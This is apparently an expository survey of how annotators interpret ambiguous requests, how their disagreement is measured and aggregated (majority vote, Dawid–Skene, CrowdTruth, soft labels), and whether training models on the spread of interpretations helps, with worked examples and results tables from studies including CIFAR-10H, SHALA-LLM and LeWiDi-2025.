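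*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and changed the question as little as possible to fit each one. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two answers, 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November 2001 for the general release. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers.

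Many of these questions are underspecified rather than ambiguous in the narrower sense. The words in a question about when "the new family guy season" comes out are clear, but the answer depends on when it is asked. For questions like this, annotators listed up to three recent events from before 2018. Whether a question was ambiguous or underspecified, the searcher presumably wanted a particular answer, but the dataset doesn't include that first-party label, which only the searcher could have supplied.

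The main weakness of this format is that annotators miss readings. Two annotators listed answers for each development question, and the overlap between their lists scored 60.8, where 100 means identical lists. A third annotator then checked and merged the lists. Each training question had one annotator and no check, and only 47% of these questions received several answers, compared with 51% in the development set. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to readings that the single annotator missed.

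Annotators also can't list every reading that grammar allows. Liu and colleagues cite a collection of parsed sentences in which 5% had at least 650,000 possible analyses when researchers counted every way that words such as "every" and "some" could interact. Someone has to decide which readings are plausible enough to write down, and the resulting list doesn't include how likely each one is.

### Choosing between two responses

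Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "John and Anna are married. How many invitations should I print?" One response recommends a single invitation for the couple, and the other recommends two, for separate households. An annotator reads the request and both responses, and records only which response is better. An annotator who picks the single invitation may have thought John and Anna were married to each other, or may have preferred that response because it was shorter or friendlier.

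Developers often assume that people can compare two responses more reliably than they can score each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 people on a graduate computer science course and 720 prompts from Anthropic's preference data. Two people judged each prompt's two responses both by scoring each one separately from 1 to 5 and by picking the better one or saying they had no preference.

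Comparing responses directly was not clearly more reliable than scoring them. The two annotators agreed on which response was better, or that neither was, for 59% of prompts when they compared directly and 54% when the researchers inferred their preferences from their scores. Adjusted for chance, agreement was almost equal, at 0.40 and 0.38.

The format seemed to change people's answers. The same annotator's scores and direct choice matched only 60% of the time. In most of the other cases the annotator was neutral in one format, but in 12% the preference reversed. The two formats also differed in which prompts caused strong disagreement, with an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean the prompts were the same.

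Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the individual prompt, but their data only partly support this. With two annotators per prompt, chance strongly affects which prompts look contested, so the overlap would be below 1 even if the format made no difference. Annotators also didn't repeat the same format, and some might have changed their answers even if they had.

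de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, studied what people read before they choose. They blurred the prompt and both responses so that annotators had to move the mouse over the text to reveal it. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 prompts with three annotators each. Annotators returned to something they had already read in 54% of trials, most often to the response they eventually chose.

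They returned to the prompt in only 26% of trials. This could be a problem for ambiguous requests, because an annotator might notice a second meaning only after seeing a response that assumes it. For example, someone who assumed John and Anna were a couple might reject the advice to print two invitations as a mistake, when rereading the request would have shown that the advice made sense.

Annotators also tended to skip the ends of responses, especially the response they rejected. They could easily miss a clarification in the last sentence, such as "If they're married to each other, one invitation is enough." Reading with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, so the exact rates may not apply to other annotation tasks.

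People who went back and forth between the two responses were also more likely to disagree with other annotators, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a sign of indecision. Ordinary preference data would not show this, because it records hesitant and immediate choices in the same way.

### Would the same person give the same answer again?

Some people may answer only because a question requires it, without having a real opinion. Survey researchers call such an answer a "non-attitude". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that preference data contains many non-attitudes. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

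The researchers also looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Such large differences were unusual. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, while 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

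Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent annotators, keeping only the half who scored below the median for inconsistency. They report that for 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. On average, the annotators they kept rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than those they removed.

This doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. The inconsistency score measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to the variation in all their ratings. It didn't test whether people gave the same answer when asked the same question again. An annotator who carefully distinguishes mild privacy problems from serious ones could therefore look less consistent than one who rates every privacy prompt as very harmful. This may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators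 were stricter.

The size of the effect is also unclear. In an appendix, the researchers simulate panels of five annotators. Drawing only on the more consistent half of annotators changes 17 verdicts, and drawing only on the less consistent half changes 11. The researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people want chatbots to use personal information, includes a retest of its participants' preferences. Ten participants compared responses to their own earlier ChatGPT queries, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their first answers. They chose the same response again in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first rated it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had rated it "slightly better".

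These participants had written the queries themselves, so they didn't have to guess what someone else meant. Even so, they changed their minds, or moved to "about the same", in about a third of cases. The sample is too small to show that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones. Rough 95% intervals for the share of preferences that stayed the same are 60% to 84% for "much better" and 41% to 74% for "slightly better", and both should be wider because the same ten people supplied all the answers. The main tests nevertheless used only "much better" comparisons, which excludes weaker preferences.

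Group averages can be stable even if individuals are not. Kamath and colleagues asked 30 new people to judge 30 of their sentence pairs, and the new averages ranked the pairs almost exactly as the old ones had, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 for another group, which saw a slightly reworded question. ChaosNLI's second set of annotators also divided in nearly the same proportions as its first. Even when a 60–40 split is stable, though, some people may switch sides each time they are asked.

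### What would a careful protocol contain?

In a careful protocol, researchers would give annotators as much of the speaker's context as possible and, where feasible, ask the speaker what they meant. They would also ask annotators what a request means before asking about responses to it. For the invitation request, annotators would write out the readings they can see, estimate how likely each one is, and then compare the responses separately under each reading. This would show whether an annotator preferred the single invitation because they took John and Anna to be a couple or because they liked the way the response was written.

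Two people should list the readings independently and a third should merge the lists, since the AmbigQA results suggest that one person will miss some. The form should also have an option for "I can't tell what this request means", separate from "both readings are plausible". Otherwise, confused annotators will have to invent a preference.

To check consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. For important datasets, they also recommend rewording 10–15% of the items without changing their meaning. These checks would miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "detailed" when the developer meant something else, so Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing some annotators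 about how they understood the instructions.

If the results show that certain items confuse everyone, Chew and colleagues recommend clarifying the items and instructions. If the results show that certain people consistently differ from others, the recommendation is to collect more information from each person and preserve the disagreement.

A review like VariErr NLI's would help separate errors from defensible readings, but it takes a lot of time. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of annotator time per sentence pair. A developer with a large preference dataset could probably review only a sample this way, and the best candidates are requests for which annotators have already listed more than one reading.

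## How are differing interpretations combined into one training target?

Suppose ten annotators read "Summarise the report for the board". Six think the user wants a summary for the directors, and four think the user wants a summary of the board's own report. The developer has ten labels but needs one training target. The table lists five options, roughly in order of how much of the information in the labels they keep.

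| Target | What the model trains on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Directors' summary | Any sign of disagreement |
| Reliability-weighted label | Directors' summary, with 94% probability if every annotator is right 80% of the time | The share of people who chose each reading |
| Soft label | 60% directors' summary, 40% gist | Who chose which reading |
| Separate labels | Ten labels, each tied to an annotator or group | Readings that the form didn't offer |
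| Set of readings | Both readings, written out | How common each reading is |

### Majority labels

Majority voting treats all annotators as equally reliable. It also gives the board request the same target as a request that all ten annotators read the same way, so the model can't learn that only the board request is ambiguous.

A close vote is also unstable. If 60% of all potential annotators favour the directors' reading, another group of ten would tie about 20% of the time and choose the gist about 17% of the time.

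### Weighting annotators by reliability

A developer can give careful annotators more influence. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes WAWA, a method that weights annotators by how often they agree with the current consensus. If the six annotators agree with it 70% of the time and the four agree 90% of the time, the directors' reading still wins the weighted vote, 4.2 to 3.6.

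Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a more principled method for patient records, where doctors may record different answers and nobody knows which is right. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, applied it to word meanings. The model has three ingredients:

- Each item has one true label, which nobody observes. A share π_k of all items have true label k.
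- Each annotator j has an error table. Its entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that annotator j answers l when the true label is k.
- Once the true label is fixed, one annotator's answer tells you nothing about another's.

Because of this independence, the probability that the true label is k and the annotators give answers y₁, y₂ and so on is π_k × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …. Dividing this product by the sum of the products for all labels gives the probability that k is the true label, given those answers.

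For example, three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 choose A, B and B, and the two labels are equally common. If the correct label is A, the chance of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is B, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of A is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although the majority chose B.

The same calculation can overturn the vote on the board request. If the six annotators who chose the directors' reading are right 70% of the time and the four who chose the gist are right 90% of the time, the gist has a probability of about 98%. WAWA kept the directors' reading because it gives a 90% annotator only slightly more weight than a 70% one. In Dawid and Skene's model, a 90% annotator's answer multiplies the odds by 9, and a 70% annotator's by only 2.3.

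A full error table can also correct for bias. If an annotator overuses one label, their choice of that label is weaker evidence than their choice of another. An annotator who gives the same mix of answers regardless of the correct label has no effect on the result.

### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

Developers rarely know the annotators' error tables in advance, and measuring them directly would require the true labels. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM) to alternate between estimating the labels and estimating the error tables.

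EM can start by treating vote shares as label probabilities, so the directors' reading begins at 60%. It then fills in the error tables by counting each item fractionally. To estimate θ_j(k, l), it adds up the probability of label k over the items that annotator j labelled l, and divides by the same sum over all the items j labelled. The average probability of label k across items becomes the new π_k. EM then uses these estimates to recalculate the label probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing, a procedure Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

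The method works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated annotators whose error rates depended on the true label. With three labels per item, it recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. In a simulation with no annotators who were usually wrong, it beat majority voting by only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

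Later models describe annotators or items differently. MACE assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or produces noise. GLAD adds item difficulty by setting the probability of a correct answer to 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). Both still assume one true label per item.

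### What happens when both readings are good?

Dawid and Skene's model treats a defensible minority reading as an error. A hypothetical dataset has 80 clear items and 20 that are as ambiguous as the board request. All ten annotators agree on the clear items, but the same six disagree with the other four on every ambiguous one. For simplicity, this example gives each annotator a single accuracy and assumes that the two labels are equally common.

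EM starts with a probability of 60% for the majority reading of each ambiguous item. The six annotators who chose it get an estimated accuracy of (80 + 20 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.92, and the other four get (80 + 20 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.88. With these accuracies, the odds in favour of the majority reading are (0.92/0.08)⁶ / (0.88/0.12)⁴, or about 800 to 1. In the next round, the estimated accuracy rises to nearly 100% for the six and falls to 80% for the four, and the model gives the majority reading a probability of nearly 100%.

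The four annotators made no mistakes, but their accuracy fell by 20 points because they read the ambiguous items differently. Their answers would also count for less on any other item where they disagreed with the six. If different annotators chose the minority reading each time, none would be singled out, but the model would still assign a probability of about 99% to the majority reading.

GLAD can reduce this overconfidence by treating the board request as difficult. If each annotator has only a 60% chance of being right, the directors' reading gets a probability of 69%. But this is the probability that it is the only correct reading, because the model still can't represent a request with two acceptable readings.

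### What happens when annotators share a mistake?

The independence assumption can make a shared mistake look like strong evidence. Suppose each of the ten annotators is right 80% of the time and judges independently. The four votes for the gist then cancel four of the votes for the directors' summary, and the remaining two give odds of (0.8/0.2)², or 16 to 1, which is the 94% in the table.

But the six may share a habit of attaching "for the board" to the verb, and so always give the same answer. Their six votes then contain only as much information as one. The four independent votes for the gist outweigh that vote by 64 to 1, and the probability of the directors' reading is under 2%. Given the same accuracies, Dawid and Skene's model would still put that probability at 94%.

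In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a similar failure with three language models as annotators. Two tend to vote together and the third tends to differ. For one pattern of votes, a model that assumes the annotators' errors are independent gives a label a probability of 96.8%, even though it has the correct error rates for each annotator. The correct probability is 3.8%. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that, under some forms of dependence, adding annotators doesn't remove the problem.

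Modeling which annotators tend to vote together can keep their shared votes from being counted as independent evidence when other annotators dissent, but it can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. If all ten annotators wrongly infer that a user wants a directors' summary, the votes contain no sign of the error. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a milder case from a corpus of names, where different annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names.

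### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the disagreement by giving each reading a share of the target. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, compared four ways to construct one. Applied to the board request, they give quite different results:

| Method | Directors' summary | Gist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |
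| Softmax of vote counts | 88% | 12% |
| Dawid and Skene, all annotators 80% accurate | 94% | 6% |
| MACE, all annotators giving the true label 60% of the time and otherwise guessing evenly | 94% | 6% |

Softmax raises e to the power of each label's vote count, then divides each result by the sum of the results. This leaves some probability on labels that nobody chose, but it also exaggerates a lead of two votes, making the leading label about seven times as probable as the other. Wright and Augenstein found that no single method trained the best model on every task, and suggested combining the distributions from the four methods they compared.

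The 60% figure is the share of annotators who chose the directors' reading, and the 94% figure is the probability that this reading is correct, assuming that exactly one is. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is itself the correct target, so a model should report 60% confidence on a 60–40 item rather than certainty.

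Vote shares are less suitable as estimates of the probability that a label is correct. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested vote shares and Dawid and Skene's model on 39 datasets labelled by people. They measured the average gap between a method's confidence and how often its chosen label matched the reference label. The gap was 12.0 percentage points for vote shares, which were generally underconfident, and 13.6 points for Dawid and Skene's model, which was generally overconfident.

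A standard correction that makes probabilities more or less extreme reduced the Dawid and Skene gap to 5.9 points. The correction requires some items with known answers, and for the board request those answers would have to come from users. These tests also assume that each item has one correct label, so they don't show that vote shares are a poor estimate of how readers split between interpretations.

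Annotators can instead provide their own probabilities. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) averages these into a soft label for each image. Suppose the six annotators are each 60% sure of the directors' reading, and the four are each 90% sure of the gist. The directors' reading then gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%, although it won the vote. Averaging probabilities uses information that is lost in single votes, but it gives overconfident annotators more influence.

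### CrowdTruth

CrowdTruth uses disagreement between annotators to measure how clear an item is and how reliable the annotators are. Aroyo and Welty (2015) developed it in *Truth Is a Lie* while asking people which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence said that when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. Some readers inferred that antibiotics treat typhus, while others found no clearly stated relation. Aroyo and Welty attribute this disagreement to the sentence, not to poor work by the annotators.

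CrowdTruth stores each item as a vector of vote counts, which is (6, 4) for the board request. The original method scored each label by dividing its count by the vector's length, √(6² + 4²), which gives 0.83 for the directors' summary and 0.55 for the gist. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so an item can express both readings. The highest score measures the item's clarity and is 1 when the vote is unanimous. Aroyo and Welty used clarity to give ambiguous sentences less weight in training and testing.

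*CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) scores items, annotators and labels together. An item's quality depends on how often pairs of annotators agree about it. Of the 45 pairs for the board request, 15 agree on the directors' summary and 6 on the gist, so its quality starts at 21/45, or 0.47. An annotator's quality depends on agreement with the others, but disagreement on a low-quality item counts less. The method recalculates all the scores until they stabilize.

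This method reduces the minority's influence much less than Dawid and Skene's model does. In the example with 80 clear and 20 ambiguous items, the four annotators in the minority get a quality of about 0.87 and the six in the majority get about 0.93. The directors' reading of the board request gets 62% of the weighted vote, while Dawid and Skene's model gives it a probability of nearly 100%.

CrowdTruth still relies on agreement, so it would give a perfect score to a mistake that all ten annotators made. A low item score can mean either that the sentence has two readings or that it is just hard to understand. Aroyo and Welty argue that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. In a review of research from 2020 to 2025, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that disagreement is technical noise. These arguments are much more persuasive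 when the training target is how readers interpret a sentence than when it is what the user meant.

### Keeping labels or readings separate

A developer can also train a model to predict each annotator's answer, which preserves patterns that a soft label loses. Suppose five of the six annotators with office experience chose the directors' summary, but only one of the four without it did. The 6–4 total doesn't show this difference between the groups. A developer building an assistant for offices might reasonably give more weight to the first group.

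*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) discusses jury learning, which models every annotator and lets the developer choose whose predicted answers count, and in what proportions. A jury drawn equally from these two groups would give the directors' reading 54%. Keeping the labels separate lets the developer calculate a majority or soft label later, but each annotator or group has to label enough items for the model to learn their labeling habits.

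A set of accepted readings records what the request could mean, but not who chose each meaning. For the board request, the set contains a summary for the directors and a summary of the board's report. AmbigQA and AmbiEnt store several readings this way. A reading with four votes out of ten is hard to dismiss as a mistake, but one with a single vote might need an explanation before it is added to the set.

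### When is each method justified?

Coyne argues that the right way to combine annotators' answers depends on why their judgements should count. Annotators might extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide. Coyne writes about preference data, but the distinction is also useful for labels.

If annotators extend the designers' judgement, they should answer as the designers would. For example, if a company has decided to treat "for the board" as naming the audience, the directors' reading is correct by policy and a single label is appropriate. The designers could overrule the annotators even if all ten chose the gist. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also selected annotators using agreement with their own judgements.

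Annotators can instead provide evidence about a fact, such as what a particular user meant. Coyne considers a single label defensible for objective facts because of Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, if annotators judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Dawid and Skene's model refines majority voting by giving more accurate annotators more weight.

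The board request doesn't meet these conditions because the annotators' votes can't be used to tell one user from another. A single label would be worse here than a percentage because it would hide how weak the evidence is, although Coyne warns that percentages can be misleading for facts. The percentage should be the users' share, not the annotators' 60%.

The annotators' split is the right evidence if the developer wants to know how readers interpret the request. For this purpose, Coyne recommends using percentages and choosing annotators who represent the population of interest. Removing people because they disagree would distort the split. A soft label of 60–40 is therefore appropriate, although ten annotators give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the directors' reading runs from about 31% to 83%.

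Annotators have authority when their decisions count because of whom they represent, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne suggests giving annotators this authority on politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance or refuse to answer. Majority rule is a natural starting point, but fairness may require giving more weight to minority groups.

A representative panel has no authority over what a user meant, but it could decide what an assistant should do when the meaning is unclear, such as choose the likelier reading or ask the user. A 6–4 vote might justify a general policy of asking. Coyne compares only single labels and percentages, not sets of readings. A set seems most useful when the assistant will ask a question or offer both summaries, because it then needs to know the options.

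Vague instructions can mix these roles. Coyne points out that annotators told only to check whether responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whose standards to apply. Perhaps the six annotators followed what they thought was company policy, while the four tried to imagine what the user wanted. The 6–4 split would then combine answers to two different questions, and no method of counting or weighting the votes could separate them.

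## Does training on the full spread of interpretations work better than training on the majority?

The board request has six labels for the directors' summary and four for the gist, so a developer can train a model on either the majority label or the 60–40 split. The model would learn different probabilities from each target, but may write the same summary either way. Whether the split is the better target therefore depends on how the developer will use the model's predictions.

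### One request, two losses

Let p be the probability the model gives the directors' summary. With a majority label, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, which keeps falling until the model is certain. With a soft label, the loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest when the model matches the split, at p = 0.6.

| Model's probability for the directors' summary | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
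|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

A model that had to choose one interpretation would choose the directors whether it gave them a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. Both models would therefore pass a test that only compares the model's top choice with the majority label. Soft labels can raise accuracy on such a test only indirectly, for example by discouraging the model from memorising a label that would have been reversed if two annotators had voted differently.

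### The image experiment behind the idea

Much of this research follows an experiment with photographs. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 images, about 51 for each, and called the dataset CIFAR-10H. The images are 32 pixels wide, so people sometimes confuse one animal with another. The researchers argued that the majority label is the best guide to how people will label an image only if everyone would choose it.

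They trained eight designs of neural network on both kinds of label. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary test images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images further from the training data, such as zebras that counted as horses. Cross-entropy improved more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the ordinary images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the distant ones. Soft labels made the networks much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right.

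These gains may not carry over to language. When annotators disagree about a blurred photograph of a cat, their disagreement reflects doubt about a fact that someone could check, whereas two readings of a sentence can both be acceptable. Most language datasets also have far fewer than 51 labels per item.

### Drawing one label at a time

A developer can also train on the split without putting percentages into the loss. Before each pass through the data, the program picks one label for each item at random, with each label's chance equal to its share of the votes. The board request then gets the directors' label in about 60% of passes, and its average loss is the same as with a soft label.

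Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared the two methods on CIFAR-10H. With all the votes available, they found no significant difference:

| Training method | Cross-entropy against annotators' split | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% |
| Majority label, slightly softened | 0.626 | 85.9% |
| Soft label | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| One sampled label per pass | 0.505 | 87.0% |
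| Blended pairs of images | 0.553 | 88.2% |

The second method moves a little probability from the majority label to the others, regardless of how the annotators voted. It helped much less than training on the annotators' split, so the benefit of the split doesn't come only from making the model less certain. The last method, mixup, trains on blends of two images and their labels. It had the highest accuracy even though it doesn't use annotator disagreement either, so a developer who only wants accuracy may have better options than soft labels.

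With five votes per image, sampling did better than soft labels, with a cross-entropy of 0.560 against 0.586. Five votes give only rough percentages, and sampling may keep the model from fitting them too closely. Its advantage did tend to grow where the five votes were further from the full distribution. But Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran each setting only five times, too few for any single comparison to remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

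### Predicting each annotator's answer

To keep track of who gave which answer, a developer can build a model with a shared part that processes the text and a separate output, called a head, for each annotator. Each head learns only from its own annotator's labels. If six heads predict the directors' summary for a new request and four predict the gist, the model has predicted a 60–40 split and which annotators are likely to be on each side.

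A large language model can predict individual annotators' labels without a separate head for each person. The developer puts some of an annotator's past answers in the prompt and asks how that person would label a new item. Adding another annotator then takes a few of their answers, while adding a head takes further training.

### Rewarding a model for matching the split

Reinforcement learning is another way to train a language model on disagreement. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write out its probability for each label, then rewarded it for coming close to the annotators' split. The reward for an item is H × (1 − D), where H is the entropy of the annotators' labels divided by its maximum, and D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' split.

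For the board request, H is 0.97. An answer of 60–40 scores the full 0.97, while an answer of 100–0 has a distance of 0.49 and scores about 0.50. When annotators are unanimous, H is zero and every answer scores zero, so the model learns only from items on which annotators disagree.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ChaosNLI, the inference dataset with 100 labels per item. They also report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases of a label or applies the label wrongly.

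| Model | Distance from annotators' split | F1 against majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.375 | 0.473 |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 0.650 |
| Reward for the split, without H | 0.192 | 0.686 |
| Reward for the split, with H | 0.181 | 0.758 |

Rewarding the model for matching the majority label made it better at picking the most common answer, but moved its probabilities further from the split among annotators than before training. Rewarding it for matching that split made it better at picking the most common answer and also brought its probabilities closer to the annotators'.

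The effect of H is harder to explain. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for the same item from each reward and divides by the spread of those rewards, so multiplying all of an item's rewards by the same number, as H does, hardly changes the result. Under the published formula, H should therefore matter mainly on unanimous items, where it removes the training signal. Yet F1 rose from 0.686 to 0.758 when the researchers included it.

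The overall advantage also varied by dataset. On GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, switching from the majority reward to the SHALA reward barely changed F1 (0.591 to 0.589), although it reduced the distance from 0.542 to 0.465. On the ChaosNLI examples taken from SNLI, an ordinary supervised method from 2022 had achieved a slightly smaller distance and higher accuracy, though in a different experimental setting. Wu and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed list of labels, so the results don't show whether the method would help a chatbot answer ambiguous requests in free text.

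### The LeWiDi-2025 shared task

Researchers can compare methods more easily when they all use the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition in which 15 teams submitted predictions for datasets with recorded disagreement. LeWiDi stands for "Learning with Disagreements". The four datasets were:

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Example | Their answers |
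|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | Steve says "hi!" and gets the reply "hi" | 1, 3, 1, 2 |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | "Oh dear" gets the reply that wine has fixed everything | yes, yes, yes |
| Paraphrase, rated from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" | −1, −3, 5, 4 |
| NLI, from VariErr NLI | 500 | 4 | "yeah i can believe that" and "I agree with what you said." | entailment, neutral, neutral, entailment |

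The sarcasm dataset also includes ratings from the people who wrote the replies. In Task A, teams predicted the split of answers for each item. In Task B, they predicted what each annotator had answered.

For irony, the organisers scored each predicted split by its Manhattan distance from the annotators' split, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the proportions. If annotators split 60–40 and a system predicts 90–10, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For NLI, they scored each label separately in the same way, because annotators could choose more than one.

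Ratings need a different measure because small errors should be penalized less than large ones. Half the annotators gave the "hi" reply a 1, a quarter gave it a 2 and a quarter gave it a 3. A system might predict that everyone would answer 4 or that everyone would answer 6. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases, since neither prediction overlaps with the real answers. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. It is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 for the prediction of 4, and 4.25 for the prediction of 6.

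To score predictions of each annotator's answer, the organisers used the share of wrong predictions on irony and NLI, and the average error divided by the scale's range on the two rating tasks. For example, predicting 1 for all four annotators of the "hi" reply gives errors of 0, 2, 0 and 1. The average error is 0.75, and dividing it by the scale's range of 5 gives a score of 0.15.

The table compares the three teams ranked highest overall with two simple baselines. The "most frequent" baseline gives every item the most common split or answer from the training data, and the other guesses at random. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same column and task are comparable.

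| Task and system | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Splits:** Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |
| **Individuals:** Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
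| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Random | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

All three teams predicted each annotator's answers and then combined them into splits. Opt-ICL trained a large language model on the competition data and filled its prompt with as many of an annotator's past answers as would fit. DeMeVa prompted a language model with ten past answers per annotator. The twinhter team trained a smaller model, with a separate training example for each pair of text and annotator.

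For the large language models, annotators' past answers mattered far more than their demographics. Opt-ICL found that past answers produced large gains on every dataset, while details such as age and gender had a negligible effect. This makes sense because someone's earlier sarcasm ratings show how readily they see sarcasm, while their age is at best a weak clue. Demographics were more useful to some smaller models, and one team reported gains from adding nationality and ethnicity in particular.

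Individual answers were hardest to predict for irony, the dataset with the most texts and hundreds of annotators. Only Opt-ICL did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, and it was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for that baseline. Error rates were much lower on the paraphrase and NLI data, which came from just four annotators. The leading systems on those datasets also used the annotators' written explanations, which most datasets don't have.

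The competition shows that models can partly predict how annotators' answers will split. It doesn't show that training on disagreement is better than training on the majority, because both baselines ignore the text and neither is a model trained on majority labels. The scores also don't show how well these systems would predict a new person's answers, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

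### Do soft labels make the top choice more accurate?

Studies from 2026 compare the two approaches directly on language data, and most find little difference in accuracy. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) studied 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of them. The researchers trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and with one head per annotator, then tested them on each dialect and on all three together. None of the 16 comparisons with majority training showed a statistically significant difference in F1.

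Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. In one tweet from their dataset, the writer tells someone who mandated a vaccine to go to jail, without stating the premise that imposing the mandate was wrong. Annotators often disagree about whether a tweet contains an enthymeme. On the test tweets, a model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the enthymemes, compared with 60.8% for a model trained on majority labels.

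The rise amounts to only five more enthymemes found, from 31 to 36 out of 51. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, the share of enthymemes found fell slightly, from 67.1% to 64.8%, although overall accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.8%. The two models also used different loss functions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Pastor and Oostdijk call the evidence preliminary. Their soft labels came from Dawid and Skene's model, not from vote shares.

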